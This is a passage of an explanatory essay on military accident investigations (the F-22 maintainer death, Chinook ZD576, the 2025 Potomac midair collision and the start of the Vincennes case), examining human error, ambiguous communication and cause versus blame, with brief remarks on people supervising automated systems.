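# Human error and ambiguous communication in military accident investigations, and what they imply for human command of automated systems

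## How the military investigates accidents, and what it means by error, cause and blame

A military accident investigation is an official inquiry into a death, an injury or a loss of equipment that no enemy caused. Armed forces hold these inquiries to prevent similar accidents and to decide who is accountable. These purposes require different rules about evidence and witnesses, so most services run a separate inquiry for each. Commanders and engineers also use the findings when they decide how far to rely on a person to supervise a weapon, a vehicle or software.

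### The death of Charles Crumlett

On 15 March 2024 a six-member maintenance team at Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson in Alaska was adjusting a missile launcher on an F-22 fighter. The launcher is a powered rail that holds a Sidewinder missile inside the aircraft's side weapons bay and extends to fire it. Staff Sgt. Charles Crumlett, aged 25, had arrived at the base a month earlier. He had worked on two other types of aircraft but had completed only the classroom half of his F-22 training, and this job was part of the practical half. A noisy auxiliary power unit was running, so the team wore double hearing protection and relied on hand signals.

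According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Procedural Failures, Poor Supervision Led to F-22 Maintainer Death*, Crumlett adjusted a fitting on the right-hand launcher while two colleagues watched, and the team then stepped back. The team chief gave a thumbs-up and walked to the cockpit ladder on the left side of the aircraft. Another member then sent Crumlett and a colleague back to the bay to replace the launcher's lock pins. The chief could not see that bay from the ladder. He used the cockpit display to retract the launcher, and it killed Crumlett, whose head was in its path. Military Times (2025) reported that the chief had meant the thumbs-up as "I will retract the launcher", but the others had read it as "all clear".

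This accident involved three kinds of failure that accident reports often conflate. The chief moved the launcher while a man was in the bay, which was a human error, an action or omission that departs from what the person intended or what the situation required. Calling it an error leaves open whether anyone was at fault. The team also had no clear guidance on who was leading the launcher task. This was a procedural failure, in which a rule, checklist or routine is missing, wrong, unworkable or commonly ignored. The thumbs-up was an ambiguous communication, a message that the sender and receiver can interpret differently while each believes it was understood.

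The line between human error and procedural failure is not always clear. Standard practice was to operate the launcher from a ruggedised laptop while watching it directly (Dayton Daily News, 2025), and the investigators faulted the chief for using the cockpit display. This appears to be human error, because he departed from a sound rule. But if crews in the squadron habitually retracted launchers from the cockpit, it was also a procedural failure, and retraining one man would do little to correct it.

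### Errors, and the conditions behind them

The psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), sorted unsafe acts by the point at which they go wrong. In a slip, a person has a sound plan but carries it out wrongly through inattention, such as by pressing the switch next to the intended one. A lapse is a forgotten step. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong, often because of a false belief about the situation. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually a shortcut with no harm intended. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A better-shaped switch prevents slips, but it doesn't help a crew who press the switch they intended to press because they have misunderstood the situation.

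On the published facts, the chief pressed the control he meant to press, so Crumlett's death involved no obvious slip or lapse. He evidently believed the bay was clear, which makes the retraction a mistake. His choice of the cockpit display looks like a violation, assuming he knew the rule. Investigators also found that maintainers widely thought the "safe switch" for the side weapons bay disabled both the doors and the launcher, when it secures only the doors.

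That belief predated the accident. Reason used "active failure" for the last unsafe act before an accident and "latent conditions" for the older weaknesses in equipment, training or organisation that let the act do harm. In his well-known Swiss cheese model, each slice is a defence and each hole a weakness, and harm gets through when the holes in a stack of slices line up. Aerossurance's *The Loss of RAF F-35B ZM152 from HMS Queen Elizabeth* lists typical holes, including poor training, weak supervision and conflict between production and safety goals. In Alaska the squadron seldom did this job, three of the six people were still in training, and the team was doing several tasks at once. One weakness of the model is that once an accident has happened, almost anything in an organisation's past can look like a hole, and hindsight bias (the tendency to see a known outcome as having been foreseeable)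 makes the hole look bigger. Investigators therefore need a further test to decide which conditions to report.

Messages go wrong in more ways than the thumbs-up did. It helps to separate four:

- The receiver never gets the message. A radio call goes unanswered, and the caller does not repeat it.
- The receiver gets part of it. A second transmission blots out two words of an instruction, and what remains still sounds like a complete sentence.
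- The message arrives whole but is underspecified. A thumbs-up shows approval of something without showing what.
- Nobody sends the message, because everybody assumes that somebody has. Whoever sends two people back into a weapons bay needs to tell the man at the controls, and can easily suppose that he already knows.

The usual protection is the readback, in which the receiver repeats an instruction so that the sender can catch a mishearing. Readback works well for the first two failures, because silence or a garbled reply alerts the sender. It helps much less with the third. If Crumlett's colleagues had answered the chief's thumbs-up with their own, both sides would have been satisfied and the launcher would still have moved. Readback has no effect when the message is never sent.

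### Who investigates

US Defense Department rules require each service to conduct both a safety investigation and a legal investigation of serious accidents. The safety investigation normally comes first, and its sole purpose is to prevent future accidents. An Air Force safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality and can deliberate on causes "without bearing a substantial burden of proof", in the words of Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations*. Eric Schwegler, operations director of the Army's Combat Readiness Center, explained the reasoning behind such promises to Army Times. A protected witness "may not lawyer up on me", he said, and may be the only witness.

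After two airmen died in Humvee accidents in the autumn of 2023, the Air Force kept the safety board's findings and recommendations on both deaths from the public, according to *New Report Details Airman's Humvee Death Amid Halt in Vehicle's Usage* (2025). A third airman died in a Humvee before the service halted day-to-day use of the vehicles in July 2024. Because the recommendations were confidential, outsiders could not judge whether the board had already recommended something that would have saved him.

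In the Air Force, an Accident Investigation Board conducts the legal investigation under the rules in the U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019). The board prepares a report for public release and preserves evidence for lawsuits, claims and disciplinary action. It receives the factual part of the safety report but not the confidential part. A member who sees privileged material must normally leave the board, with a limited exception for the legal advisor and the recorder. Only the board's president gives an opinion on the cause. The federal statute in OpenJurist's *10 USC 2254* requires the report on an aircraft accident to include this opinion when the evidence is sufficient, and it bars courts from treating the opinion as evidence.

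The other American services and Britain divide the work differently.

| Inquiry | Who appoints it | What it may conclude | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| US safety board | A senior commander or the service's safety centre | Causes and recommendations, for prevention only | No substantial burden |
| Air Force Accident Investigation Board | The convening commander | Facts, and the president's opinion on cause | Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) |
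| Army AR 15-6 inquiry | A commander | Findings and recommendations, including on discipline | Preponderance of the evidence |
| Navy command investigation | A commander | Facts and, where the commander asks, opinions and recommendations | Preponderance of the evidence, in general |
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | The US President appoints its members, with the Senate's consent | Probable cause and safety recommendations | No fixed legal threshold |
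| British Service Inquiry | For serious accidents, now usually the Defence Safety Authority | Facts, contributing factors and recommendations, without blame | Panels commonly grade their conclusions by likelihood |

An AR 15-6 inquiry is named after the Army regulation that governs it. The commander who appoints the investigating officer can accept, change or reject the officer's findings. A Navy command investigation goes up the chain of command, and each senior officer adds an endorsement that may approve, amend or overrule the report. Anyone who reads only the investigator's text may therefore miss the Navy's final position. In both services, the appointing commander may also have been in charge of the activity under investigation.

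The NTSB is a civilian agency outside the military chain of command. It can subpoena witnesses, who may bring a lawyer and need not incriminate themselves. According to a U.S. Air Force pamphlet on investigations, witness statements to the NTSB are not privileged and their relevant portions become public record, though the agency's report is not admissible in court.

Two details of the U.S. Air Force rules affect how far researchers can rely on its reports. Until April 2015, a board president needed "clear and convincing" evidence to name a cause. The Air Force then lowered the standard to a preponderance of the evidence, so a causal finding from 2010 rests on firmer proof than the same words in a report from 2024. Once the convening commander approves a report, board members must destroy their notes, e-mails and drafts, which leaves later researchers only the approved text and the surviving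 evidence.

The Air Force instruction also does not require an accident board for enemy action or suspected friendly fire. Other kinds of investigation, which commanders often appoint, have to deal with mistaken attacks.

### Chinook ZD576 and the standard of proof

On 2 June 1994 an RAF Chinook helicopter, ZD576, flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in western Scotland, killing all 29 people on board, four crew and 25 members of Northern Ireland's security and intelligence community. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) later examined the limited evidence. The RAF had fitted neither a cockpit voice recorder nor a flight data recorder, and fire had badly damaged the wreckage. A yachtsman had seen the helicopter flying level beneath the cloud that covered the hill. Data from the navigation computer indicated that the crew selected their next waypoint when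 they were less than a nautical mile from the lighthouse on the coast, kept heading towards the high ground, and were in an ordinary cruise climb about three seconds before impact. Four minutes before the crash, one of the crew had called military air traffic control at Prestwick, but nobody answered and the crew did not repeat the call.

The RAF's Board of Inquiry considered three scenarios and judged it most probable that the pilots, Flight Lieutenants Jonathan Tapper and Richard Cook, had chosen a rate of climb too low to clear the hill. It made no finding of negligence. The report then went up the chain of command to two senior officers, as RAF procedure required. On the same evidence, Air Vice Marshal John Day concluded that both pilots had been "negligent to a gross degree", and Air Chief Marshal William Wratten agreed.

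RAF regulations allowed a finding of negligence against dead aircrew only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". The phrase came from a working party led by Air Commodore D. J. Hine in 1982 and 1983. A surviving pilot could call evidence, cross-examine witnesses and have the whole case heard afresh in any disciplinary proceedings, while a dead pilot could not mount a defence or appeal. Hine's group also heard that some crews were ejecting too late in emergencies because they expected a finding of negligence if they abandoned the aircraft. The group wanted to take accident investigation away from the chain of command. The RAF refused, but accepted the very high standard of proof instead.

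Nobody had explained what the phrase required. Day asked for legal advice, and the RAF lawyer who gave it could not find out where the rule came from. He reasoned that people are almost never absolutely certain, that the standard had to be achievable in some cases, and that any finding is the subjective opinion of whoever makes it. On that reading, two air marshals who had no doubt were entitled to find negligence. The Ministry of Defence defended the finding for years on similar grounds, arguing that a genuine doubt would rule it out but an implausible conjecture would not.

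The ministry's argument has some force, because no investigation answers every question, and if any imaginable possibility could defeat a finding of negligence, the finding would be almost impossible to make. The ministry also argued that the pilots were negligent before any technical failure, since they were approaching land in poor visibility and should already have taken action to avoid it. Philip and his colleagues rejected the ministry's reading because they took the test to be objective. The decision-maker's own certainty could not remove a doubt that other competent people held, and he could ignore a doubt only if no sensible decision-maker would entertain it. The Board's doubts were rational, which was enough to rule out the finding.

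Philip and colleagues also found that the two officers had filled gaps in the evidence with assumptions. An inspector from the civilian Air Accidents Investigation Branch found no sign of a malfunction but told the Board that he could not verify that the helicopter was serviceable before the impact. Day relied on his own judgement instead of heeding that caution. Neither officer considered why experienced pilots would have acted against their training and instinct, because they regarded the question as speculation. The reviewers thought the question was an obvious source of doubt.

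In July 2011 the Defence Council set the finding aside, as Vigilance reported. The evidence had barely changed in seventeen years, and the reading of four words in the regulation settled the matter. If the regulation had required proof only on the balance of probabilities, the Board's preferred scenario might have supported a finding against the pilots. Under the criminal standard of reasonable doubt, the result would have been open to argument. Lord Jacobs had asked in a parliamentary question, recorded in Hansard's *HL Deb 11 July 2000 vol 615 c21WA* (2000), how a "most probable cause" could be reconciled with a requirement of no doubt at all. The two phrases are compatible only if they belong to separate findings, one about what probably happened and one about whether the pilots deserved blame.

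W. H. Tench, a former head of the civilian investigation branch, advised in 1986 that assessing negligence did nothing to help find a cause and made witnesses less open. In 1997 ministers barred Boards of Inquiry from attributing blame in cases of unnatural death or serious injury. In 2008 Service Inquiries replaced the boards and separated investigation from the operational chain of command.

The review cleared the pilots, but Liam Fox, the Defence Secretary who had commissioned it, told Parliament that the exact cause of the crash would never be established, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mull of Kintyre Review* (2011). The argument has since moved to whether the newly upgraded helicopter type was airworthy, a possible latent condition. In June 2026 Fox said that the Ministry of Defence may have misled him and the reviewers about this, West Coast Today's *Former Defence Secretary*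 (2026) reported. In July the High Court refused the families a judicial review because they had applied too late, and did not rule on their evidence. By then the ministry had recalled about 280 files from its archives, according to West Coast Today's *‘Meet us and listen’* (2026), and officials were still working through them in September.

### Cause, contribution and culpability

The U.S. Air Force distinguishes between causes, substantially contributing factors and culpability. A cause is an act, omission, condition or circumstance without which the accident would not have happened. A substantially contributing factor played an important role, but correcting it would not by itself have prevented the accident. Culpability means whether someone deserves punishment or another sanction, and the board president's opinion does not address it. Commanders and courts decide it separately, though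 they may use the evidence that the board collected.

In the Crumlett case the board named two causes, the failure to follow prescribed procedures and the failure to maintain supervisory direction and awareness. Pacific Air Forces' *Fatal aircraft mishap investigation results released* lists the false belief about the switch, the rarity of the job and the attempt to do several tasks at once as contributing factors. The misread thumbs-up is in neither list. It still seems to meet the Air Force's own test for a cause, because colleagues who understood that the launcher was about to move would hardly have gone back to the bay. A board president presumably treats the signal as part of the failure of supervision, which is defensible, but anyone who counts causes from the headline findings will record this accident as one of procedure and supervision and miss the ambiguous message.

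Wording can also shift a weakness from a machine to a person. In July 2025 the refuelling boom of a KC-46 tanker jammed in an F-22's receptacle, then broke free and struck the tanker's tail. The boom's stiffness was a known deficiency of the KC-46, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Boom Operator and F-22 Pilot Errors Combined in $10 Million KC-46 Mishap*. The board president named the boom operator's control inputs as the cause. Air Mobility Command's summary gave the contributing factor as the F-22 pilot's failure to account for the stiff boom. This wording mentions the design flaw but attributes the failure to the pilot, who was a student.

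Readers outside the services tend to take all of this as blame. When an Air Force board reported on a maintainer who lost control of a bomb-lift truck and set an F-16 on fire, the press account was titled *Air Force Maintainer Blamed for Causing Fighter Jet Fire with Lift Truck* (2024). But a sanction requires a further decision by someone with the authority to impose it. After a B-1 bomber crashed in South Dakota in January 2024, the board criticised the squadron's culture, and a wing commander then used those findings to relieve a subordinate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Relieves Group Commander for Loss of Confidence After B-1 Crash*. When 19FortyFive's *Think the F-35 Has Issues?* covered the findings in the Crumlett case, the service had announced no disciplinary action.

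These distinctions become harder to apply when a machine does more of the work. In supervisory control, a machine carries out the task while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Crumlett's team chief was partly in this position, because he gave a command at a display, a powered mechanism carried it out, and he could not see the result. Someone who supervises an automated weapon or a team of software agents depends even more on displays, alarms and labels. These are also messages, and they can fail in the same ways as messages between people. For example, the name "safe switch" was accurate for the F-22's bay doors but wrong for its launcher.

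## One collision, three official reports: Washington, 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The collision killed all 67 people on board, 64 in the jet and three in the helicopter. A congressional subcommittee reported first, in the House Oversight Committee's *The DCA Incident* (2025). The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) followed in January. The Army finished its report in May 2026, but its contents became public only in October, through press accounts such as the Los Angeles Times' *Army identifies systemic failures behind D.C. midair collision* (2026). The three bodies agree on most of the facts but disagree about which ones to call the cause.

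### The last two minutes

The jet, flight 5342 from Wichita, was approaching from the south to land on runway 1, as most northbound arrivals did. About five minutes before the collision, the tower controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, to widen the gaps between arrivals so that waiting aircraft could take off. An aircraft that switches to runway 33 leaves the straight approach, swings right and then turns left across the river. Its path crosses the east bank, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had charted a helicopter route with a ceiling of 200 feet. The Black Hawk was flying south along that route. Its pilot was taking an annual test in night-vision goggles, while an instructor beside her handled the radio and looked out for other aircraft.

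The NTSB reconstructed the final minutes from both cockpit recorders, radar and the tower's tapes. The controller told the helicopter crew 117 seconds before the collision that a regional jet was just south of the Woodrow Wilson Bridge, "circling" to runway 33. Radio reception in the helicopter had been poor throughout the flight, and its recorder captured the message with the word "for" in place of "circling". The instructor answered that he had the traffic in sight and requested visual separation, which makes a pilot responsible for keeping clear of an aircraft he can see. The controller approved the request. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching from the south in the dark.

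Twenty-six seconds before the collision, an automatic conflict alert sounded in the tower. Six seconds later the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the "C-R-J" in sight, meaning the jet, a CRJ700. Three seconds after that he told them to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds during the instruction, which blocked the words "two five pass behind that". The instructor replied that he had an aircraft in sight and again requested visual separation, which the controller again approved. The helicopter and the jet were less than a nautical mile apart. Six seconds before the collision, the instructor told his pilot to come left, adding, "I think that's why he's asking". The jet's crew pulled up about one second before the impact, at 278 feet.

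The instructor probably took the second broken message for a repeat of the question about the jet, as his word "asking" suggests. He heard only the jet's type and the start of the helicopter's callsign, straight after that question. Nobody can confirm how he understood the message, but his reply fits a question and repeats no part of an instruction.

John Cox, a retired airline pilot who runs a safety consultancy, took a stricter view in the Los Angeles Times' *Helicopter crew in collision with plane may not have heard key instruction* (2025). He said that once the crew accepted visual separation, keeping clear was their job, and that they could have asked the tower to repeat anything they suspected they had missed. He is right about the formal responsibility, but people ask for a repeat only when they notice that something is missing, and "for runway three three" sounds complete.

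### What "traffic in sight" confirmed

The instructor's reply confirmed that he could see an aircraft, but not which one. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the agency's full analysis of this exchange in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. At the time of the first message, the approaching aircraft were between about 3 and 20 miles away and would have looked from the helicopter like a tight cluster of lights near the horizon. NTSB staff who stood near the same spot with night-vision goggles found it hard to tell which light was closest to the bridge. The instructor answered almost immediately. The NTSB concluded that he had not identified flight 5342 and had probably picked out the wrong aircraft.

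The evidence for that is indirect, because everyone who could have confirmed it died, but several facts are consistent with it. The crew had talked about cranes and other nearby objects during the flight, yet the instructor never pointed the jet out to his pilot. His last instruction, to come left, would have taken the helicopter further from the aircraft heading for runway 1, so he seems to have thought the jet was one of them, but it was approaching from the left. In the previous year only 5 to 7 per cent of northbound arrivals had landed on runway 33, and some pilots in the unit had never encountered one while flying the helicopter's route.

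The controller accepted the reply because it was the correct one. FAA rules require a crew to identify the other aircraft before requesting visual separation, so the request implied that they had done so. In practice, it had become less reliable evidence of this, because it was also partly a way to get permission to proceed. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered such calls before he had found the aircraft, if he knew it was far away. Everyone involved had a reason to let this continue, because without visual separation the controller would have had to keep helicopters and jets a mile and a half apart or 500 feet apart in height. That would have meant holding helicopters and telling some jets to abandon their landings.

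The second exchange had the same weakness. The controller asked whether the crew had the jet in sight without saying where to look, so a pilot watching the wrong aircraft could sincerely answer yes. If he had said "ten o'clock", the instructor would have known to look left.

The jet's crew may also have relied on the reply. Helicopters and airliners used separate radio frequencies, so the two crews could not hear each other, but the controller spoke on both. The jet's crew could hear him ask about their aircraft and then approve visual separation. If they were listening, they had reason to think that the helicopter's crew had seen them. Their collision-avoidance system called out "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the impact, but below 900 feet it does not tell a descending crew to climb or descend, and their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic call alone.

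### A busy controller and an alert he did not give

One controller was doing two jobs that night, directing both airliners and helicopters. According to Homendy, he was handling between 7 and 12 aircraft during the 20 minutes before the collision. He told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" some 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he had about ten aircraft. He said he would have asked for a second controller if two more helicopters had arrived. One helicopter then left, and he carried on. About 90 seconds before the collision, the number of aircraft rose to 12. In the last two minutes, he and the pilots on his frequencies made 29 transmissions.

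The tower had enough people on duty to split the jobs. The supervisor, who could have ordered the split, had been supervising for more than two hours without a break. The supervisor later said the split had been unnecessary because the helicopters came one at a time, but five were on frequency in the final minutes before the collision. The assistant controller, whose main duties included watching for conflicts, was writing down what the helicopters were doing.

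When the controller saw that the two aircraft were too close, FAA procedure called for a safety alert to both crews. A standard alert gives the position of the other aircraft, tells the pilot what to do where feasible, and ends with the word "immediately". The controller instead asked a question and then gave the instruction that the helicopter's crew did not hear. He never told the jet's crew about the helicopter. The NTSB's explanation is that asking a question takes less mental effort than working out a position and a manoeuvre, which is plausible because he had been switching between a dozen aircraft.

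The conflict alert did not help the controller much. It looked and sounded the same whether the danger was remote or immediate, and it was audible behind 18 of his transmissions in the half-hour before the collision. In research the NTSB cites, 81 to 87 per cent of alerts were nuisance alerts. He still reacted within about six seconds. But he first asked the crew for a judgement they had already got wrong, which took longer to produce a result than issuing a standard alert would have.

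### Three accounts of the cause

| | House subcommittee | NTSB | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it set out to examine | Failures within the Defense Department | The probable cause of the collision, without assigning blame | The collision, and what the military should change |
| Main finding | "Missteps" by the helicopter crew, and gaps in Army training and coordination | The helicopter route, the FAA's neglect of warnings, and overreliance on visual separation | Breakdowns at every layer, above all two broken radio transmissions |
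| Treatment of the radio failures | Acknowledged in the text, but the list of missteps faults the pilot for not following an instruction | Among the findings, but absent from the statement of probable cause | The "most salient contributing factor" |

The House Oversight Committee published its report five weeks before the NTSB's. Its subcommittee had held three briefings with defence officials and otherwise relied largely on the NTSB's preliminary work, testimony from hearings and press reports. Two of the four missteps it identified are questionable. One was that the pilot failed to follow the controller's instruction to change course, but the report later says that part of the instruction may never have reached the crew. The other was that the helicopter's ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's position, "was turned off". The NTSB found that wrong settings, probably dating from installation,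 had disabled it, and that the crew had probably switched on a mode that should have started the broadcast.

The ADS-B broadcast would have made no difference, because radar was already tracking the helicopter and the jet carried no equipment to receive the signal. WTOP News' *Congressional report critical of military actions in January crash near Reagan National* (2025) presented the opposite view before anyone had tested it. The station's aviation expert said that the crash probably would not have happened if the crew had been using ADS-B and had not been wearing goggles. The subcommittee was more careful, noting that the NTSB was still examining the point.

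In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cited the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failing to review the route, and failing to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. It then cited the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. It listed other factors as "also causal", including the helicopter crew's ineffective visual separation, the tower team's loss of awareness under a high workload, and the Army's failure to tell pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

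In a statement attached to the report, Homendy wrote that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence". The Board's list of causes does not fully support this, since it includes what the crew and the controllers did. Her point is better read as advice not to end an investigation at human error. An investigator who stops at the instructor's reply will recommend that pilots look harder, but the agency has argued for years that looking harder does not overcome the limits of human sight.

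The Army's lieutenant general wrote that "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management caused this accident" before singling out the two transmissions, according to the Los Angeles Times. He also stressed that the controller could have prevented the collision. He criticised the tower's non-standard wording and incomplete traffic advisories, according to Military Times' *US Army report cites systematic failures in 2025 helicopter and jet collision* (2026). He found fault with the Army as well, reporting that helicopter crews had repeatedly failed to fly their minimum hours, that many of the battalion's helicopters had no collision-avoidance system, and that a working group with the FAA had never discussed near misses.

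AVweb's *Army Report IDs Failures in DCA Midair Collision* quotes the Army's report as stating that, "in agreement with the NTSB", the inability to hear clear transmissions contributed directly to the accident. The NTSB did find that the lost words reinforced the crew's belief that the jet was no threat, but its probable cause and list of contributing factors do not mention radio reception or blocked transmissions. As with the thumbs-up in Alaska, a researcher who coded only the official cause would miss the failed message.

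### Five changes that might have prevented it

When investigators call something a cause, they are usually making a claim about what would have happened if that one thing had been different. The evidence in this case is good enough to test several such claims, though the results are only estimates.

Even if the crew had received both transmissions in full, the word "circling" would only "possibly" have alerted them to the jet's path, according to the NTSB's analysis. The instructor did hear that the jet was heading for runway 33, and an aircraft heading for runway 33 has to cross the helicopter route, so he already had the information but needed a moment to work it out. The right word might have spared him that step. He had little time for it, because in the previous 47 seconds he had reported the helicopter's position, coached the pilot on her pedals, directed a turn, corrected her altitude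 and pointed out a crane.

"Pass behind" would have reached him about 17 seconds before the collision. He believed the jet was ahead and to his right, so the instruction would have puzzled him and might have made him look around. He would then have had to find the jet outside his goggles' field of view, against the lights of the city, and get his pilot to turn. Clear radio would have given the crew two more chances to avoid the collision, but it is hard to say whether either would have been enough.

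A separate helicopter controller would have had five aircraft to watch instead of twelve. The NTSB concluded only that the crew "might have received" a more timely and effective advisory. Some controllers preferred the combined job because they did not have to coordinate with a colleague. A second controller would have worked under the same habits, and would probably have received and accepted the same quick "traffic in sight". The benefit would have come later, when a controller with fewer aircraft would have had a better chance of noticing that the two were converging before the alarm sounded.

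A simpler change might have helped as much. If helicopters and airliners had shared a frequency while one controller handled both, the Black Hawk's crew would have heard the jet's pilots accept runway 33 and then read back their landing clearance, giving them the missing information twice more, from a different speaker. A shared frequency would also have been more crowded, making blocked transmissions more likely, so the NTSB asked the FAA to study the idea instead of recommending it outright.

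Several permitted errors in the helicopter's altitude system added up, and the crew probably saw a reading about 100 feet too low. The helicopter collided with the jet at 278 feet while its crew believed they were under the 200-foot ceiling. If the reading had been correct and the crew had flown at exactly 200 feet, the helicopter would have been 78 feet lower. The jet would probably have passed over it, and everyone on both aircraft might well have survived.

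But pilots could not be expected to keep to the altitude limit that precisely. Army standards allowed them to stray 100 feet either side of the intended altitude, and of 523 flights analysed on that stretch of the route, 260 exceeded the limit at some point. Even a helicopter flying at the limit along the shoreline would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the correct glidepath, and closer if it drifted towards the middle of the river, as this one had. An accurate altimeter would have made this collision a near miss, but the route would have stayed the same and later flights would have faced the same risk.

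Closing the route whenever jets were using runway 33 is the most likely of the five to have prevented the collision. It would almost certainly have worked whatever anyone heard, said or saw, because the helicopter would not have been there. The FAA removed that section of the route from its charts in March 2025. Changing the route has drawbacks, since the helicopters have to fly somewhere else, and the NTSB's data showed clusters of close encounters on other approaches too.

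That judgement does not rest on hindsight alone, because there were warnings before the collision. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and a group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing the route. They later asked for danger spots to be marked on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that "hotspots" is a term for hazards on the ground. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on this route and the one leading into it came within 500 feet of airliners 348 times, but nobody was using the data that would have shown this.

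### Why each body chose its own counterfactual

The U.S. Air Force counts something as a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. The route easily meets that test, and the altimeter probably does. The transmissions and the missing second controller may meet it too, as may the lack of a standard safety alert, since the NTSB found that either crew could have acted on one. Because so many conditions can meet the test, an investigator needs another reason to rank one of them first.

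The NTSB puts the route first because its aim is prevention. Homendy's statement quotes Steve Wallace, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, who called the root cause "the thing that you have to change so it doesn't happen again". Removing the route protects every later flight, including those with bad radios and tired controllers. But this standard is less useful for explaining the particular night. Helicopters had used the route for years without a collision, so the reasons this crew and this jet met must also include the change of runway, the missing word, the press of a switch and the helicopter's height.

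The Army's choice answers that narrower question better, because "two broken radio transmissions" describes what was unusual about the last two minutes. It also suits the Army, because a broken transmission sounds like a technical fault. The phrase leaves out that someone in the helicopter broke the second transmission by pressing a switch, and it does not explain why the crew twice reported seeing an aircraft they had probably not identified. If the Army had led with the crew's visual separation or its altimeters, which the NTSB also called causal, it would have put its own failure first. This does not show bad faith, since the radio failures were real and the Army listed its other failings. But an organisation that ranks the causes of its own accident has an interest in the ranking, so its first item is worth checking against somebody else's list.

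The remit had more influence on the findings in the House report. The subcommittee asked what had gone wrong inside the Defense Department, so it found military failings. Their prominence doesn't mean that the subcommittee judged the FAA's failings to matter less. The NTSB could recommend changes to anyone, and it addressed 33 of its 50 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army.

The main group of passengers' relatives argued that both completed investigations showed that aircraft need equipment that lets pilots see nearby traffic. The NTSB's simulations support this argument. In those simulations, a newer collision-avoidance system in the jet, modified to keep giving instructions down to 300 feet, reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent. A version for helicopters, still in development, reduced it by more than half. Such equipment has an advantage over a clearer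 radio call because it identifies a particular aircraft and does not depend on a pilot's belief about which one he is watching.

The families posted on social media every day for months, pressing the Army to release its report. After its release, the family of Sam Lilley, the jet's first officer, said it showed that "the system failed everyone that night", and listed altimeters, near-miss reporting, training and safety culture. These are all failings of organisations, and press accounts of the report don't mention any commander or official it held responsible for them. When a report finds that every part of a system failed, there may be nobody to answer for a particular part. For instance, someone either decided not to act on the altimeter problem or never learned of it, which would be a different failure.

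A safety investigation is right to leave that question alone, for the reasons given earlier about witnesses and candour, but somebody still has to address it. So far the clearest acceptance of responsibility has come in court. According to the House Oversight Committee, the United States admitted on 17 December 2025, in a lawsuit over the crash, that failures by the Army and the helicopter's pilots had contributed to the loss. The pilots are dead and the Army is an institution, so the admission does not hold any living individual responsible.

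## Air defence crews and automated identification: Vincennes, Patriot and Gettysburg

In the Washington collision, a pilot probably applied a controller's words to the wrong set of lights. Air defence crews face a harder version of the same problem because they rarely see the aircraft. They see a symbol on a screen with a number, a height and a label, and may have about a minute to decide whether to destroy whatever the symbol represents. Both machines and people contribute to the label. After three mistaken attacks between 1988 and 2024, investigators had to work out how the label came to be wrong.

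All three crews used IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that sends an aircraft a coded query and reads the reply. Replies come in several modes. Any aircraft can answer in Mode 3, which civil air traffic control uses, while Mode 2 is military and Mode 4 is encrypted. A correct Mode 4 reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed will not reply either.

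### USS Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with Iran's air force. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The fullest official account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

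The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missile launchers. The Aegis tapes recorded the airliner's flight and many of the crew's button presses. They show an ordinary departure: the aircraft, flying at about 380 knots, climbed continuously until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It was a little over three miles from the centre of a civil airway 20 miles wide, and it answered IFF queries only with a civil Mode 3 code.

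The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. This belief began when the petty officer who supervised identification saw a brief Mode 2 reply, probably a real signal, with a code that American intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner's symbol soon after take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved towards the ship, but the area from which his IFF set accepted replies stayed over Bandar Abbas. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal to the ship. The petty officer announced a possible F-14 on the internal voice circuit, and another operator added "F-14" to the aircraft's symbol on the large screens.

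The crew had chances to correct this. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, they checked the airline timetable but found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, Dubai was in a different time zone and the flight was late. One officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, to Captain Will Rogers and his air-warfare adviser. Rogers raised a hand, which acknowledged the message but, like the thumbs-up in Alaska, did not show how he had understood it.

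The ship also broadcast nine warnings on two distress frequencies to an "unidentified aircraft" or "Iranian fighter", identified by its course, speed and height. Fogarty thought pilots could not tell from this which aircraft the crew meant. The airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and two air traffic control centres. The crew took his silence as a sign of hostility.

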